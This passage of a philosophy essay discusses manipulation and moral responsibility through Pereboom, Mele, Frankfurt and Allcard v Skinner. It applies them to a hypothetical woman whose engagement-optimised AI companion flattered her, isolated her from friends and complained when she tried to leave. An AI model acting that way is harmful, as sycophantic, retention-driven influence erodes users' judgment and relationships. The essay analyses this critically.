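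Plum's training and circumstances together guarantee the murder. The companion, by contrast, accounts for only part of the change in Ruth, and even the whole change did not guarantee that she would give her savings away.

She could also have stopped using the companion, though it is uncertain how freely. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people can come to want a companion more while enjoying it less. If that happened to her, stopping was easier in the first month than in the twentieth.

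These differences matter to most people when they judge Ruth, but not to Pereboom. He thinks Plum is excused because causes beyond Plum's control settled the decision. If determinism is true, the app, the divorce and everything before them did the same for Ruth, and other causes would have settled her decisions if she had never installed the app. The four-case argument therefore cannot show that people who use companions deserve less blame than people who do not. Showing that would require a relevant difference between the companion's influence and ordinary influences, but the argument's second premise is that there is none.

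### Whether Plum is responsible after all

The philosopher Michael McKenna divided the possible replies into two kinds. In a *hard-line* reply, the compatibilist rejects the first premise and maintains that Plum may be responsible even when the neuroscientists manipulate him. In a *soft-line* reply, the compatibilist accepts that Plum is not responsible and looks for a relevant difference between him and an ordinary person. McKenna prefers the hard line because he expects that whenever a compatibilist finds a difference, an opponent will redesign the example to remove it.

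McKenna's own argument runs Pereboom's in reverse, starting with the ordinary case. Plum has grown up normally, can feel remorse and can weigh moral reasons, and a fair-minded person who is undecided about determinism would say it is at least unclear whether he escapes blame. If no relevant difference separates any case from the next, the same must hold in the training case, the programming case and the direct-control case. McKenna adds, as De Marco and Cyr recount, that real people sometimes undergo radical changes they neither foresaw nor controlled, for instance when they become parents or convert to a religion. We still hold them responsible. Our sense of who is to blame developed around people like these, so it may be a poor guide to a man whose brain is controlled by radio.

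Frankfurt goes further in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*. He accepts that a manipulator could give someone an entirely new character, and insists that the person would then be responsible for acting on it. He argues that circumstances outside our control form all of us, and that it doesn't matter whether another person arranged them. On this severe view, if Ruth was thinking clearly and stood behind her new convictions when she attacked Martin, the company's two years of influence do not reduce her blame. Nor does her blame reduce the company's, since blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

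Pereboom replies that McKenna starts from the wrong kind of doubt. The reasonable initial attitude to the ordinary case, he argues, is to have no opinion and stay open to whatever might clarify it. The manipulation cases could clarify it, but McKenna's doubter treats the inquiry as closed and carries her doubt into them unchanged. This criticism is fair, but an open-minded inquirer could also let the ordinary case change her mind about the case with the neuroscientists, so the two sides now mostly disagree about which example to trust.

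Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, tries to break the tie by imagining a scientist who first controls only Plum's arm, making it shoot White although Plum has no wish to kill her. Nobody would blame Plum. The scientist then intervenes at earlier and earlier points in the chain of causes, until he is controlling the brain. Moore thinks Plum remains blameless throughout. A hard-liner can answer that the later cases differ in an important way, because once the scientist works through Plum's desires and reasoning, the shot expresses what Plum wants. Moore's example makes that answer harder to accept, since the scientist controls the outcome as fully at the end as he did at the start.

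A middle position suits partial influence better than either extreme. De Marco and Cyr describe several philosophers who think manipulated people are responsible, but less so. Montminy and Tinney, for instance, argue that doing the right thing is harder for Plum under direct control, because he refrains from killing in only a few of the situations close to his own. The same reasoning applies to Ruth, who attacks Martin after two years with the companion. If she would have held back in ninety of a hundred slightly different versions of that morning without the companion, but in only thirty with it, doing right was harder for her and she is less to blame. The proposal needs some limit, though, because a man with a long habit of violence would also hold back in few versions of his morning, and most people would not excuse him.

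### A programmed doctor on television

The hard line is difficult to believe when one reads about Plum, who comes across as a machine that commits a murder. Sofia Jeppsson, whose defence of the hard line Moore discusses, blames the way philosophers tell the story. The Doctor in the television series *Star Trek: Voyager* is a hologram that runs on a program an engineer wrote. Viewers know this, but they follow him as he weighs his options, and they praise and blame him as they would anyone else. They hardly think about his program determining what he does. Jeppsson suggests that we would judge Plum the same way if we knew him as well as we know a character in a series.

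She also argues for trusting the viewer's judgment. Even if Plum found out about the neuroscientists, the discovery would not help him decide whether to kill White, because whatever he chose would be what they had arranged. He would still have to weigh the money against the wrong of murder. When we deal with other people, we normally see their choices as they do, and treating them only as the products of causes would be cold and disrespectful.

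Pereboom answers that a sound judgment has to consider both the person's reasons and the manipulation. That seems right for Ruth's case. The Doctor is in one way a better comparison for her than Plum, because his engineer did not foresee or intend the Doctor's particular acts, just as the company did not intend the attack on Martin. But a court also needs to know whether the companion left Ruth's judgment intact or slowly wore it down, and taking up her point of view cannot settle that. Her reasons seemed good to her each evening, and they would have seemed equally good in either case.

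### Whether direct control leaves anyone to blame

Demetriou's soft-line reply addresses the 2001 version of the first case, in which the neuroscientists produce Plum's every state. Pereboom also says that Plum regulates his own behaviour, and Demetriou asks how both can be true.

The neuroscientists may merely pass signals along, so that each of Plum's thoughts leads to the thought it would have led to anyway. Then they make no difference, Plum controls what he does, and there is no reason to excuse him. Or they may override him, so that his thoughts do not produce his later thoughts and each one comes separately from the neuroscientists, like the frames of a film. Plum is then not really reasoning, and Demetriou concludes that he is not an agent, that is, someone who acts at all. A compatibilist can agree that this Plum deserves no blame, because an ordinary person in a deterministic world,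 unlike him, does act from her own earlier thoughts. The argument therefore fails at its first or its second premise, whichever way Pereboom fills in the details.

Matheson thinks there is a third way to fill them in, and it is the nearest thing in this literature to an adaptive AI system. Normally, a thought never produces the next one alone. If someone is hungry and finds cake in the fridge, her decision to eat it depends on both the hunger and the cake. A friend who knows we are wavering about something we agreed to do may badger us just enough to keep us to it. Matheson's neuroscientists work like that friend. After their first intervention they monitor Plum's brain, and when a thought looks too weak to lead where they want, they add what is missing. His thoughts still cause his later thoughts, so he remains an agent, but he hardly seems responsible for the murder. Matheson adds that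 the neuroscientists could work from outside the skull if the location of the equipment is a concern, using a drug to start the selfish reasoning and inaudible sounds to keep it going.

An AI companion that fits its reply to each message has the same kind of feedback loop. Its loop differs in strength and in aim, since it steers toward more conversation rather than toward a particular act. But if Matheson is right, two years of this feedback would not stop Ruth from being an agent, and her lawyer could not use Demetriou's reply.

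Matheson is a compatibilist, but he defends the argument because he thinks compatibilists have not yet answered it. He grants that Demetriou has a point about a man whose thoughts have no effects, but denies that Pereboom's argument needs such a man.

Other soft-line replies depend on how a person acquired her values. The most influential use the philosopher Alfred Mele's examples, in which someone's values change overnight, to defend the history-sensitive view that such a past can excuse her. The programming case is meant to block replies of this kind, because the neuroscientists finish programming Plum before he has any values to lose.

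### One manipulated person and a whole manipulated world

The neuroscientists manipulate one man, whereas determinism would apply to everybody. Latham and Tierney (2022) argue in *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism* that this difference is relevant. They start from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which are part of ordinary relationships. We can exempt one manipulated man from these attitudes and still hold them toward everyone else. If determinism were an excuse, we would have to exempt everyone, ourselves included, and the practice of holding people responsible would collapse or change beyond recognition. Strawson thought that human beings could not seriously exempt everyone.

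Pereboom could revise the examples so that neuroscientists manipulate all human beings, including one another. Latham and Tierney reply that it would then no longer be obvious that Plum is blameless. Or he could make Plum the only person whose actions are determined by the past. Plum might then be blameless, but nothing would follow about a world where everyone's actions are determined.

They also consider influences that reach many people but not all. An excuse that covered 99.9 percent of the population would wreck the practice almost as surely as one that covered everyone, but they have no firm answer for an excuse that covered half. This makes their view hard to apply to feeds, which influence a large share of people in some populations. If an influence's reach decides whether it can excuse, a company could weaken each user's excuse by signing up more users, even though the effect on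 each user stayed the same. That is hard to accept, and it suggests that the number of people affected matters less than what happened to each of them.

Moore raises his own objection by imagining billions of manipulators, one for each person, and reports that nobody seems responsible in such a world. Pereboom disputes the other half of the argument. He agrees that giving up basic desert would change our relationships, but thinks they would survive and might improve. The objection is therefore most persuasive to readers who already share Strawson's view that responsibility depends on what our practices can accommodate.

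### How ordinary people judge manipulated agents

Both sides rely on intuitions about Plum, and several researchers have asked non-philosophers for theirs. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) describes a study by Adam Feltz that used Pereboom's own cases. Participants' ratings of free will, responsibility and blame differed across all four. Feltz also found that a brain tumour excused people significantly less than a human manipulator did, even when the effects were similar. Pereboom holds that a machine without a designer would excuse Plum as much as the neuroscientists do, but this evidence suggests that many people would disagree.

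To find out which feature of manipulation lowers responsibility, Murray and Lombrozo wrote six stories in which one cause sets off another and someone dies. In one, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a drugged pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill, and he knocks over a table to kill the man opposite. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut, and the businessman knocks over the table on purpose because he would rather kill someone than be scalded by the splashing coffee. Each story had four versions, with a human or a non-human in each of the two roles. In the first experiment, 480 Americans each read one of the 24 versions, about 20 per version, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each party was responsible, acted freely, deserved blame and caused the death.

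Readers assigned less responsibility to a person when someone had deliberately manipulated her. Six further experiments tested features of the manipulation separately, such as whether the manipulator foresaw the manipulated person's act and whether he intended the death. The largest reduction came from *bypassing*, which means getting someone to act without going through her own beliefs and deliberation, for example by planting a desire with a drug. Changing a person's surroundings so that she would decide to act had less effect.

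*What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada, 2011) reports two studies in which people read stories about manipulation. Sripada used statistical methods to see which of their other judgments went with the judgment that the victim was not free. In the story that Murray and Lombrozo recount, a man kills a woman after a scientist has indoctrinated him. In the comparison version, the scientist never carries out his plan. The more people thought that the scientist had corrupted the information the man reasoned from, or that the killing did not fit who he was deep down, the less free they judged him to be. Sripada concludes that people are reacting to damage to the victim's mind, as compatibilists say, rather than to the mere fact that his values came from outside. The inference is open to some doubt, because people who have already decided to excuse the man may then suppose that he was damaged.

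These studies make Pereboom's second premise less obvious, but they don't refute him, because ordinary judgments can be inconsistent and he offers reasons for ignoring the differences that people respond to. The studies also matter in court because jurors are ordinary people. If jurors judge as these readers did, Ruth would get more sympathy if the companion cut her off from other sources of information than if it merely persuaded her, because she reasoned from what reached her. She would get less sympathy if the company never intended the attack. In another study, by Phillips and Shaw, which Murray and Lombrozo cite, readers blamed workers less for attacking a village when their government had manipulated them into it on purpose than when its influence was unintended.

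### Responsibility without deserved blame

The four-case argument covers only a world in which determinism is true, so Pereboom needs other arguments for a world in which it is false. He argues that if a decision depends partly on chance, nothing about the person settles which way it goes, and she has no more control than she would under determinism. Some philosophers hold that people can cause their decisions without being caused to do so. Pereboom accepts that this might give people enough control to be responsible, but he thinks it does not fit our best physical theories. He concludes that nobody ever deserves blame or praise in the basic sense.

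That includes the managers who had the figures on heavy users and did not change the design. Causes beyond their control led to their decision, just as they led to Ruth's. A lawyer who used Plum to excuse Ruth and then told the jury that the managers deserved to suffer would be contradicting himself. To treat them differently, he would need a soft-line difference, such as evidence that the companion had damaged Ruth's judgment and that nothing had damaged the managers' judgment in the same way.

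Pereboom still holds people responsible in a *forward-looking* sense, which includes a form of blame. If someone has done wrong, others may ask her why she did it and whether she thinks it was right. If her answers reveal a tendency to act badly, they may ask her to work on it. According to Caruso, Pereboom justifies this by the aims of protecting possible victims, repairing relationships, and improving the wrongdoer's character. The conversation can succeed only with someone who responds to reasons. Many compatibilists regard that capacity as the basis of desert, but Pereboom uses it to decide whom it makes sense to talk to. Disappointment and sorrow can replace resentment, which in his view often provokes resistance.

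Praise can still be justified in the same way. Praising a tester who voiced unease in the ChatGPT episode would encourage her, and perhaps others, to speak up in future.

Pereboom compares detaining dangerous offenders to quarantine. We may confine people with a serious infectious disease even if they are not at fault, but only as far as the danger requires, and fairness obliges us to try to cure them. On this model, a court could keep Ruth away from Martin and arrange treatment for her. If the risk was small, it might only monitor her. It could not make her suffer on the grounds that she deserved it, and Pereboom thinks most existing prisons would not meet this standard. He also favours preventing crime by changing the conditions that produce it, which in this case would include the app's design.

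This kind of responsibility is divided differently from damages. Ruth can change only her own conduct, while the managers can change what happens to every user, so the aim of protection gives them more responsibility even if their failing was no worse than hers. The three aims don't provide the percentages a jury needs to divide damages, but compensation can continue without basic desert, because strict liability already works without blame.

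Pereboom's theory is weakest when the danger has passed. Suppose that by the time of the trial Ruth has deleted the app and recovered completely, and the company has redesigned its product and replaced the managers. Protection and moral improvement then give little reason to call any of them to account. Martin may feel they still owe him an answer for what they did. Pereboom can agree that they should give him one, but only to repair their relationship with him, and Martin may not want a relationship with them.

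## People whose values were changed: whether history affects responsibility

Someone who rejects Pereboom's conclusion might blame the managers but blame Ruth less because of how she became a person who would attack Martin. She acquired some of her values from a product the managers ran. Compatibilists disagree about whether a person's past can excuse her if her state of mind when she acts meets every other condition for responsibility.

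### Ann and Beth

Ann and Beth are philosophy professors in an example that Alfred Mele published in 1995. Ann works extremely hard because she values her work above nearly everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, and she works only as much as she must. Their dean wants more from Beth, so the dean has psychologists work out which values drive Ann and has neuroscientists implant those values in Beth overnight, without her knowledge. Beth wakes up devoted to her work and acts on her new values.

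Ann seems to deserve credit for her long hours, but Mele thinks Beth doesn't, at least for what she does the next day. If that's right, the reason must lie in their pasts, because their minds are now almost exactly alike.

Harry Frankfurt denied that how people came to have their desires affects their responsibility. He distinguished *first-order* desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from *second-order* desires, which are about other desires, such as wishing not to want the cigarette. A smoker who hates his craving but gives in to it acts against part of himself. Someone acts fully as herself if she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her, has no reservations about it, and finds that it fits the rest of her outlook. Frankfurt wrote that in such a case "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). Beth meets these conditions, so on Frankfurt's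 view she is as responsible for her long hours as Ann is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the two positions with weight and sunburn. Frankfurt thinks responsibility is like a person's weight, which depends only on how she is now. On a history-sensitive view, responsibility is more like a sunburn, since a red patch of skin, however it looks, is a sunburn only if the sun caused it.

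Mele later described a case with higher stakes, which Cyr quotes in *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*. Sally, once a self-centred teenager, has worked hard on her character and become one of the kindest people on Earth. One night psychologists erase her values and implant new ones. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but after thinking it over she sees no good reason to resist it, and she kills him that afternoon. Mele judges that she is not responsible. According to Cyr, most participants in some studies of similar cases seem to agree.

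In *Manipulated Agents*, a review of the book that contains this story, Wenzel suggests that Frankfurt could reply that Sally is not herself that day and so doesn't really identify with her desire. But the only thing wrong with her identification is where it came from, so this reply concedes that history matters. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues instead that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to their responsibility. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* argues that a reversal of values can reduce blame but doesn't remove it. Ruth's values changed much less than Sally's, so reduced blame is probably the most her lawyer could hope for.

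### What kind of past excuses someone

Mele now proposes that a person is not responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

- For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the act attracted her.
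- Because of the change, she either could not bring herself to do otherwise or could do so only by drawing on the implanted values.

This condition describes one kind of past that excuses. It doesn't say what kind of past a responsible person must have.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility requires a particular kind of past. They call the process that leads to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, its *mechanism*. A responsible person's mechanism must respond to reasons and be her own. She makes it her own by coming to believe that her choices affect the world and that other people can properly resent or thank her for them. She must have formed these beliefs from evidence, not through brainwashing. People normally form them this way as they grow up. Beth did not acquire her new motives through any such process, so on their view she is not responsible for acting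 on them.

Critics reply that manipulators could produce these beliefs too, along with the experiences that seem to support them. The theory would also exempt from responsibility a man who never came to see himself as answerable to anyone, although people often blame someone for refusing to admit his part in a harm.

### When the change takes two years

Ruth does not meet Mele's condition. Her change was gradual, she agreed to use the app, and her old values did not make giving away her savings unthinkable, since she began at 10, not zero, on the invented scale. Some of those values probably survived and could have helped her refrain from attacking Martin.

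Ruth may still not be fully responsible, because she may have another excuse. Mele accepts one in the case of Mike, a nasty little boy whom manipulators make kind overnight. Mike is too young to have long-standing values, so the condition doesn't cover him. Mele is still strongly disinclined to hold him responsible for a kind act the next morning, because the manipulators implanted the values behind it and Mike would otherwise have had no chance of doing it. Ruth could offer a weaker version of this excuse, to the extent that the companion rather than the divorce made the attack likely.

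Frankfurt would ignore the two years. But Ruth would have the start of an excuse if, on the day of the attack, part of her wanted to be rid of her hatred, as the smoker wants to be rid of his craving.

On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, her responsibility depends on whether she was still using the same mechanism to decide. If she attacked Martin after ordinary deliberation, she had made that mechanism her own long before she installed the app, and the companion only gave it new material. If two years of agreement had turned it into a different mechanism, she may never have made the new one her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory offers no principled way to tell one mechanism from another, which is a serious gap when the change is gradual.

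Suppose Ruth also approved of each step because, judging by the values she had that month, she accepted any change of up to 3 points on the scale. Going from 10 to 60 in 24 months takes about 2.1 points a month, so every step was within her limit. But if someone had asked her in the first month whether she wanted to end up at 60, she would have said no, so her 24 approvals don't amount to approval of the whole change. In *Cults and Persuasion*, Corvaglia describes a similar process in cults, where recruits slowly select themselves into the group as it gradually asks more of them.

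But a shy girl of 15 might also be appalled by the barrister she will be at 40, even if she approves of every step on the way, and nobody would excuse the barrister's choices for that reason. A gradual change also gives a person chances to stop, and Ruth had about 700 evenings when she could have stopped. How far those evenings count against her depends on whether she could still judge what was happening to her.

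### Three tests for a harmful process

One test, which Mele used in 1995, is whether the process bypassed a person's capacity to assess her new values. Brain surgery bypasses that capacity completely. Ruth's conversations with the companion did not bypass it, because she read the replies, thought about them and agreed. Taken literally, the test excuses Beth but almost no one outside philosophers' thought experiments.

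On a looser version, the question is whether the process weakened Ruth's judgment while making use of it. Leuenberger, in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, gives a reason to suspect that it might. A companion is badly placed to correct a user's self-deception because it has only the user's account to go on, can't watch her behaviour or talk to people who know her, and tends to agree with her. Leuenberger adds that talking to one can also prompt reflection, as keeping a diary does. To find out which happened to Ruth, a psychologist could look at how she handled criticism in other areas. If she still accepted corrections at work and took unwelcome advice from her doctor, her judgment was probably sound, and ending the friendship looks like a choice. If she could no longer tolerate disagreement about anything, ending it looks more like the result of damaged judgment.

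Another test is whether the person could have shed the new values. Mele imagines Mabel, who can instantly undo any change that manipulators make to her mind. Cyr finds it plausible that Mabel is responsible for what she does whatever her history, because she could have got rid of the values she acts on. Nobody has Mabel's power. An honest accountant can't stop valuing honesty within a few days, but she is still responsible for her honest acts. Mele has since dropped the idea of "unsheddable values" from his conditions. In Ruth's case it is more useful to ask what she could have done over several weeks. Her options shrank as she lost the friends she might have gone back to.

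The remaining test is whether the person would endorse the process if she learned how it worked. Beth might well pass, because with Ann's values she could be grateful to the dean. If a process changes the values a person judges by, her later approval is weak evidence that it was harmless. Her later disapproval may be unreliable too, since by the time of the trial Ruth has a legal interest in disowning her convictions. Better evidence would be what Ruth would have said after six months. If she would have deleted the app on seeing the company's figures about heavy users, then the company's silence affected who she became. That would count against the company even if Ruth remained to blame.

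| Test | Beth, the morning after | Ruth, after two years | Someone raised to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the process bypass her judgment? | Yes | No, but it may have weakened it | Partly, when she was very young |
| Could she have shed the values? | Not that day | Probably at first, less easily later | Not easily |
| Would she endorse the process? | Quite possibly | It depends when one asks | Probably |

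The tests of shedding and endorsement give similar results for Beth and the honest woman, so neither explains why only Beth has an excuse. Damage to judgment is a better guide, and it also helps with cases of upbringing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ishtiyaque Haji holds that a child's values are authentically hers if her upbringing leaves her able to assess them and act against them. On his view, if parents beat sweetness into a child, her sweetness is not authentic.

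### Tracing responsibility to earlier choices

Even if Ruth's judgment was damaged when she attacked Martin, she may be responsible for letting it get that way. Finding responsibility in an earlier choice like this is called *tracing*, and the standard example is a drunk driver. In the version Cyr recounts, Van is so drunk that he doesn't realise he is impaired, and he unwittingly kills a pedestrian. He is responsible for the death if he was responsible for getting so drunk. His responsibility is *indirect*, because it derives entirely from the earlier choice.

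Ruth's earlier choices were to install the app, go back to it every evening and end a friendship over a warning. But tracing seems fair only if she could have foreseen roughly what these choices might lead to. Van didn't have to foresee this particular pedestrian's death, because everyone knows that drunk drivers kill people. When Ruth installed the app, she might have foreseen that she would see less of her friends, but she could hardly have foreseen giving away her savings, let alone attacking a former colleague. Tracing therefore makes her more responsible for her isolation than for the attack.

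She knew more about the risk after her friend's warning, but by then she may have been less able to act on it. There may have been no month when she both understood the danger and could easily stop. Ignoring the warning counts heavily against her if it came in the fifth month, but much less if it came in the twentieth. Either way, she would be to blame for carelessness about what she was becoming, a lesser fault than deciding with a clear mind to hurt someone.

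The managers are easier to blame in this way, because they had the figures on heavy users and nothing suggests that their judgment was impaired when they left the design unchanged. If they had used those figures to warn users clearly, a user who carried on would be more responsible for what followed.

Tracing is weakest when the user began as a child. A girl who starts scrolling at ten has little idea what years of it might do to her, and she is barely responsible for starting. At twenty, she also cannot say that the feed replaced values she had spent years building, because she had not built any when she started. She can still be responsible as an adult. As Mele points out, if people were responsible only for acts that came from a character they were already responsible for, no child could become responsible for anything.

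Michael McKenna, whom Mele quotes, thinks it is "just dumb luck" which values small children start with. On his view, how they got those values doesn't matter, although some values are so bad that they impair moral agency. Mele disagrees. If manipulators gave Mickey, a kind little boy, nasty values, it would seem unfair to blame him for being unkind the next morning, partly because he had already begun to learn from the results of his own behaviour. A ten-year-old who absorbs values from a feed has begun to learn in this way too. When she is twenty, it is reasonable to ask how much opportunity she has had to question those values, and whether the feed made questioning them harder.

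### Whether the company manipulated her

Ruth's own excuse doesn't require a manipulator. Whether anyone manipulated her matters more for the company's blame.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They give the example of Facebook, which, according to a leaked strategy document, could tell from young people's activity when they felt stressed, anxious or like failures. An advertiser could use that information to reach them when they were most insecure, without their knowing why the advertisement had appeared at that moment. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the same scholars add that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, and that the damage to autonomy is a deeper harm than any financial loss.

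Ruth knew that she was talking to software and could read every reply, but she could not see that the company had optimised the system to keep her talking. If that optimisation explains why the replies drew her away from her friends, the influence was hidden in the relevant sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are usually obvious to their target. The same is true of some of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, in which an AI companion openly complains when the user wants to leave.

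An algorithm can also arrive at such tactics without anyone intending them. Some philosophers conclude that the algorithm then doesn't manipulate, or does so only in a loose sense. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is always careless, though only sometimes hidden. On this account, an influence is manipulative when the influencer disregards whether it shows people good reasons for doing what he wants. This fits a company that measured whether Ruth stayed in the conversation and not whether she had good reason to. The account may be too broad, since it could also cover a café that plays slow music so that customers linger.

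Whether the company's influence counts as manipulation may not matter much for judging the company. Anne Barnhill, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests identifying the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence of that sort is wrong. In this case, the feature is that the managers knew what was happening to heavy users and kept the design.

### Feeds and what people want to want

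Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies Frankfurt's distinction to feeds. The behaviour that feeds learn from is a poor guide to second-order desires. Someone who pauses on a video for twelve seconds may like it, may consider it a waste of time, or may have stopped scrolling because her husband spoke to her. Brown quotes a simplified formula for ranking posts. Without its deductions for fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait, it is:

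Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time)

P is the probability that the user will respond that way. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking an angry political clip, a 10 percent chance of commenting and a 5 percent chance of sharing, and would watch for half a minute. If the formula counts time in minutes, the clip scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 2 = 2.9. For a science lecture, the chances are 20, 2 and 2 percent, and she would watch for 0.3 minutes, so it scores 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.66. The formula ranks the clip first even if she wishes she preferred lectures, because it has no term for that wish.

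Many people have such wishes. Brown cites an experiment in which 78 percent of participants set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override, and kept them to the final weeks without being paid to. Overall, the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks.

Feeds can also help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines. But Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with conservative religious content because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Farah wrongly infers that her own behaviour is conservative and distances herself from her relatives. Brown therefore wants users to get explanations for recommendations and more control over their feeds, but concedes that many people ignore the controls they already have.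 A user with complete control might also never get the kind of suggestion that surprised House.

Beth's case is harder for this account because the neuroscientists changed both her first-order and second-order desires, leaving them in harmony. If a feed strengthens a habit that a user despises, she can complain that it is working against what she really wants. If over several years it also changes what she wants to want, the conflict disappears, and by Brown's measure of alignment she is more authentic than before. Brown could reply that authenticity also requires self-understanding, which the user lacks if she doesn't know what shaped her, but then her history matters, contrary to Frankfurt.

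### Friends, schools and advertisers

If Ruth's past makes her less to blame, the same may seem true of everyone, since friends, teachers and advertisers shape people too. The philosopher Gary Watson examined this worry through the case of Robert Harris, who murdered two boys. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson quotes a newspaper description of the crime and Harris's callousness afterwards, then an article about his life of abuse, youth detention and prison. This past gives readers a reason to feel ambivalent about blaming Harris, though Watson doesn't suggest that it left him unable to act responsibly. A person's history can therefore affect how others judge him without excusing him.

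The company could argue that it couldn't avoid influencing Ruth, because any reply would have pushed her in some direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of Jones, who is taking a crowded underground train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The example shows that a company can be to blame for a deliberate influence even when some influence was unavoidable. It doesn't show that Ruth is less to blame than if the same influence had come from a friend.

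Whether the influence came from an AI or a person should make no difference to how much she is to blame. If a human friend had flattered her every evening for two years until she could no longer take criticism, she would have the same excuse. But most friends don't behave like that, because they have needs of their own, get annoyed and hear about her from other people. Leuenberger observes that both sides are invested in a working human relationship, whereas an AI companion belongs to a company that can change it or shut it down at any time. Schools influence children for years, but pupils meet many teachers and classmates who disagree with one another, and a good school teaches them to question what they learn there.

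Advertising is a closer comparison because it is commercial and planned. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith likened its target to a man beset by demons that give him a passion for silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. Michael Phillips later gathered extensive evidence that such critics vastly overestimate advertising's power. Claims about AI companions call for the same caution, since some of the measured effects on people's opinions and wellbeing are small. But unlike a poster, a companion can remember what a person confided and reply to her.

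Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates the terms of a particular relationship. People expect a salesman to flatter them but would be alarmed if their doctor did. A company that offers Ruth an AI friend invites her to trust it as she would a friend, even though it designed the AI to keep her talking.

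## Allcard v Skinner: gifts made under long influence

Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth's history can excuse what she did, but English judges settled a narrower version of that question long ago. A court can examine why someone wanted to give property away, and if another person's influence produced that wish in an unacceptable way, it can order the recipient to return the property. Lord Eldon, then Lord Chancellor, was already asking "how the intention was produced" in 1807. Lawyers call this ground for undoing a gift, will or contract *undue influence*. It belongs to equity, the rules that the old Court of Chancery developed where the ordinary law gave unfair results. Ruth would rely on it to recover the savings she gave to the commune.

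### Miss Allcard's gifts

In 1868 a London clergyman, Mr Nihill, introduced the 26-year-old Miss Allcard to the Sisters of the Poor. He had founded this Anglican sisterhood with its superior, Miss Skinner. Miss Allcard's wealthy father died the same year and left her money. She formally joined the sisterhood in 1870, and from 1871 she gave Miss Skinner cash and railway stock, most of it by 1874. Allen (2022), in *Allcard v Skinner*, puts the total at £10,171, or roughly £1.35 million in 2020 prices.

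By the time of the largest gifts, Miss Allcard had taken a vow of poverty and accepted a rule of obedience. When the superior reproved a sister, the sister had to kneel in silence and treat the superior's voice as the voice of God. Another rule forbade her to consult outsiders without Miss Skinner's consent. The vow allowed her to give her property to the poor instead of the sisterhood, but the judges thought she must have felt that Miss Skinner expected some of it. When Miss Allcard spoke of leaving, Miss Skinner told her she was bound for life.

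Miss Allcard left the sisterhood in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued Miss Skinner to get her money back. Miss Skinner had kept nothing for herself. Most of the money had gone on the sisterhood's charitable work, in which Miss Allcard had taken part, though Miss Skinner still held some railway stock.

The trial judge, Mr Justice Kekewich, ruled against Miss Allcard. He gave most weight to the early period, when she understood the vows and rules and had advice from her brother, a barrister. In effect he traced her later gifts to an earlier free choice. In the Court of Appeal in 1887, Lord Justice Bowen agreed that her original intention was relevant, but held that a court must examine the donor's condition when she made the gift. By 1874 Miss Allcard could neither disobey nor freely ask anyone's advice. Lord Justice Lindley accepted that she had freely chosen the life that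 restricted her, but did not think this was enough to protect the gifts.

This disagreement matters whenever influence builds up slowly. On Kekewich's approach, Ruth's choices in the first month would count heavily toward validating a gift two years later, whereas the Court of Appeal's approach would focus on her state when she gave her savings away.

The Court of Appeal's approach to gifts is consistent with tracing a drunk driver's responsibility for killing a pedestrian back to his drinking. The death can't be undone and someone has to answer for it, whereas a gift can be returned, and the recipient loses only something she never paid for.

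### Why the judges presumed influence

The appeal judges found that nobody had deceived Miss Allcard and that the only pressure on her came from the vows and rules themselves. They still presumed that influence had produced the gifts. Lindley called religious influence the most dangerous and powerful kind, and explained that courts had not required proof of influence because the circumstances often made proof impossible. Lord Justice Cotton said that the court intervened on grounds of public policy, to prevent abuse of such relationships, and not because the recipient had done anything wrong.

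A superior could therefore behave honourably throughout and still have to return a large gift. The ruling also has no bearing on whether Miss Allcard was responsible for her other actions. For example, the presumption of undue influence would not have helped her if she had struck a visitor in 1874.

Miss Skinner could have rebutted the presumption by showing that Miss Allcard had a real chance to decide for herself. That defence failed because Miss Allcard had no independent advice. Ridge (2003), in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence*, points out that the missing advice counted against Miss Skinner even though Kekewich had observed that Miss Allcard would have rejected contrary advice as a temptation of the devil. The requirement makes more sense as a duty on the recipient than as a prediction about what the donor would have done, because a superior who has to send a sister to a lawyer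 before accepting her inheritance can't also forbid her to speak to one.

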